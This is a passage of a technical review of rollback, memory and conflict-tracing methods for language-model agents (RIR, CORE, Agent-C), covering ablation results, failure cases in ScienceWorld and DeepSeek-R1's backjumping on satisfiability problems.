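| Memory, no rollback | 34.0% | 75.6% |
| Rollback, memory hidden from the agent | 35.4% | 74.2% |
| Memory, always return to the start | 35.8% | 71.6% |
| Memory, choose a checkpoint in one stage | 36.2% | 72.0% |
| Full RIR | 36.7% | 79.7% |

With the larger model, returning to the start or choosing a checkpoint in one stage was worse than never backtracking, while choosing a checkpoint in two stages was about four points better. With the smaller model, the three ways of choosing a checkpoint were within one point of each other, or about two of the 271 tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is best.

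With DeepSeek-V3, the full method also did better than either part alone. It solved 76.8% of the ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 70.5% with only the memory and 69.4% when the agent could not see the memory. Unlike plain retries, RIR changes both the starting point and the context, and these results suggest that each change makes the other more useful.

RIR can restore only what it controls. On GAIA, it deletes files created after the checkpoint and restores modified ones. In the two simulations, it can reset the environment and repeat the earlier actions. It cannot retract an email or undo other irreversible actions in outside systems. Agent-C avoids part of this problem by checking a call before it runs, but this prevents only the harm that the formal rules cover.

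### When the written record is wrong or useless

Yu and colleagues also describe two failures in detail, both from runs with a larger step limit than in the main tests. In the first, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand, so it could not pick up anything else. The simulation responded to each attempt with "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed these failures to the objects, and the memory eventually listed the correct cloth as impossible to pick up.

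The early rollbacks returned to states where the agent was still holding the towel, because the selector counted the towel as useful progress. The fourth rollback went back far enough that the agent's hand was empty, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again. By then, the memory had made the agent less likely to try the cloth, so the attempt failed despite the correct rollback point.

The restore counts did not prevent repetition either. Six of the nine rollbacks returned to the same checkpoint. In one explanation, the selector described a count of 1 as lower than a count of 0. A program would not make this error, so a system that keeps such counts should enforce them in code rather than ask a language model to compare them.

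In the second failure, the choice of checkpoints was more reasonable but the lesson was less useful. The agent had to make red paper and found a recipe for mixing paper with red paint. After a first attempt to pick up the paper failed, the reviewer decided that the agent was using the wrong name or method. The agent then tried 39 actions with different verbs and names for the paper. It read the recipe 13 times and found the paint, but never tried to mix the paint with the paper. Fourteen rollbacks did not help, because each new attempt started with the same vague explanation.

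The memory also failed to recognize paraphrases because it compared entries by their exact wording. For example, it stored two lists of the same objects as separate facts because their order differed. In the red paper run, two thirds of the new knowledge restated earlier entries. A written record can cover many wordings of a failure, but a program must be able to tell when two records mean the same thing before it can merge, count or withdraw them.

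A record can also be wrong without causing a failure. In a ScienceWorld task, the agent tried to pick up a battery that was in another room. The reviewer attributed the failure to the wording of the command, and the memory contained the same explanation. The rollback happened to return the agent to the room with the battery, where the same command worked. Success after a rollback therefore does not confirm the recorded explanation, and a system should not keep a record longer just because the next attempt succeeded.

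### Backjumping in a model's own reasoning

Some models can look for the cause of a conflict without a controller. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave several models random satisfiability problems with up to 10 variables and three literals per clause. Such problems are hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, because around half have a solution and simple rules of thumb give little guidance. DeepSeek-R1, an early model trained to reason in writing, was more accurate on the hard problems than the other models were on the easy ones.

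The researchers examined some of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and found that the model often jumped back to the latest choice involved in a conflict. In one case, setting variable 6 to true required variable 1 to be both true and false. The model traced the contradiction to variable 6 and changed that variable's value. GPT-4o made one choice after another and never went back.

DeepSeek-R1 still gave the wrong answer to that problem. It stopped with part of the search unexplored and concluded that there was no solution. It also kept using a variable's value after backtracking had removed it. This may be because the model cannot erase its reasoning, so the old assignment stays in its context. CORE's controller avoids this kind of error because it keeps the list of current decisions itself.

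The model searched less systematically when the researchers posed the same kind of problem as planning a menu to suit several people's tastes. In one such case, it reported a solution to a problem that had none. The difference between formulas and everyday language matters for safety because a rule about prose has no numbered clauses the model can use to trace a conflict. The study describes individual examples and does not count how often the model jumped to the right place, so it shows that a language model can do this kind of search but not how reliably.

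### Formal and written records

The methods differ in how they detect a failure, how they trace its cause, and whether the model can disregard the record.

| Method | Detects the failure | Finds the cause | Effect of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE with certified cores | A program | A program | Blocks the combination |
| SureGen | A language model | A solver | Blocks the value everywhere |
| Agent-C | A solver | The fixed structure of a tool call | Makes the failed tokens less likely |
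| RIR | A language model | A language model | Adds text that the agent may ignore |

A formal nogood is exact, and the controller can enforce it whether or not the model retains it. But it matches only what its keys can represent, and an incorrect nogood keeps excluding good solutions. CORE can give 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 the same key because arithmetic defines when two expressions are equal. Ordinary language has no comparable rule, so a formal record of an agreement to write fake reviews could miss paraphrases of it, just as the tree of failed prefixes can.

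A written record such as "do not agree to invent customers" would cover that agreement in any wording. It might also cause the model to refuse a novelist's legitimate request, or have no effect. In the hand towel example, the agent noted that earlier attempts to clean the towel had failed, then tried it again. A written lesson changes the probabilities of the next attempt by an amount that has to be measured. In CARE, even a fixed apology with no description of the failure achieved most of the benefit of a full self-criticism, so an improvement after a written reflection does not prove that the model used the reflection's content.

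RIR is the closest of these systems to a recovery method for rules that no program can check, because language models make all of its judgements about failure and cause. But its agents received evidence from their environment, such as the contents of a cabinet or a command that had no effect. A chat model that writes a fake review gets no such evidence of failure. The guard model has to both detect the violation and provide the evidence for the lesson, so one misjudgement can produce a false alarm and a false explanation for it.

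CORE's soft cores let a suspected cause influence the search without banning anything. In the ablation, they achieved 74.9% success, one percentage point less than certified cores, but needed 31% more verifier calls. This is encouraging for safety rules where a system can only guess what caused a violation. However, programs could still check many of the steps in those tasks and correct a bad guess, whereas a guard model that misjudges a response may well misjudge the next attempt in the same way.
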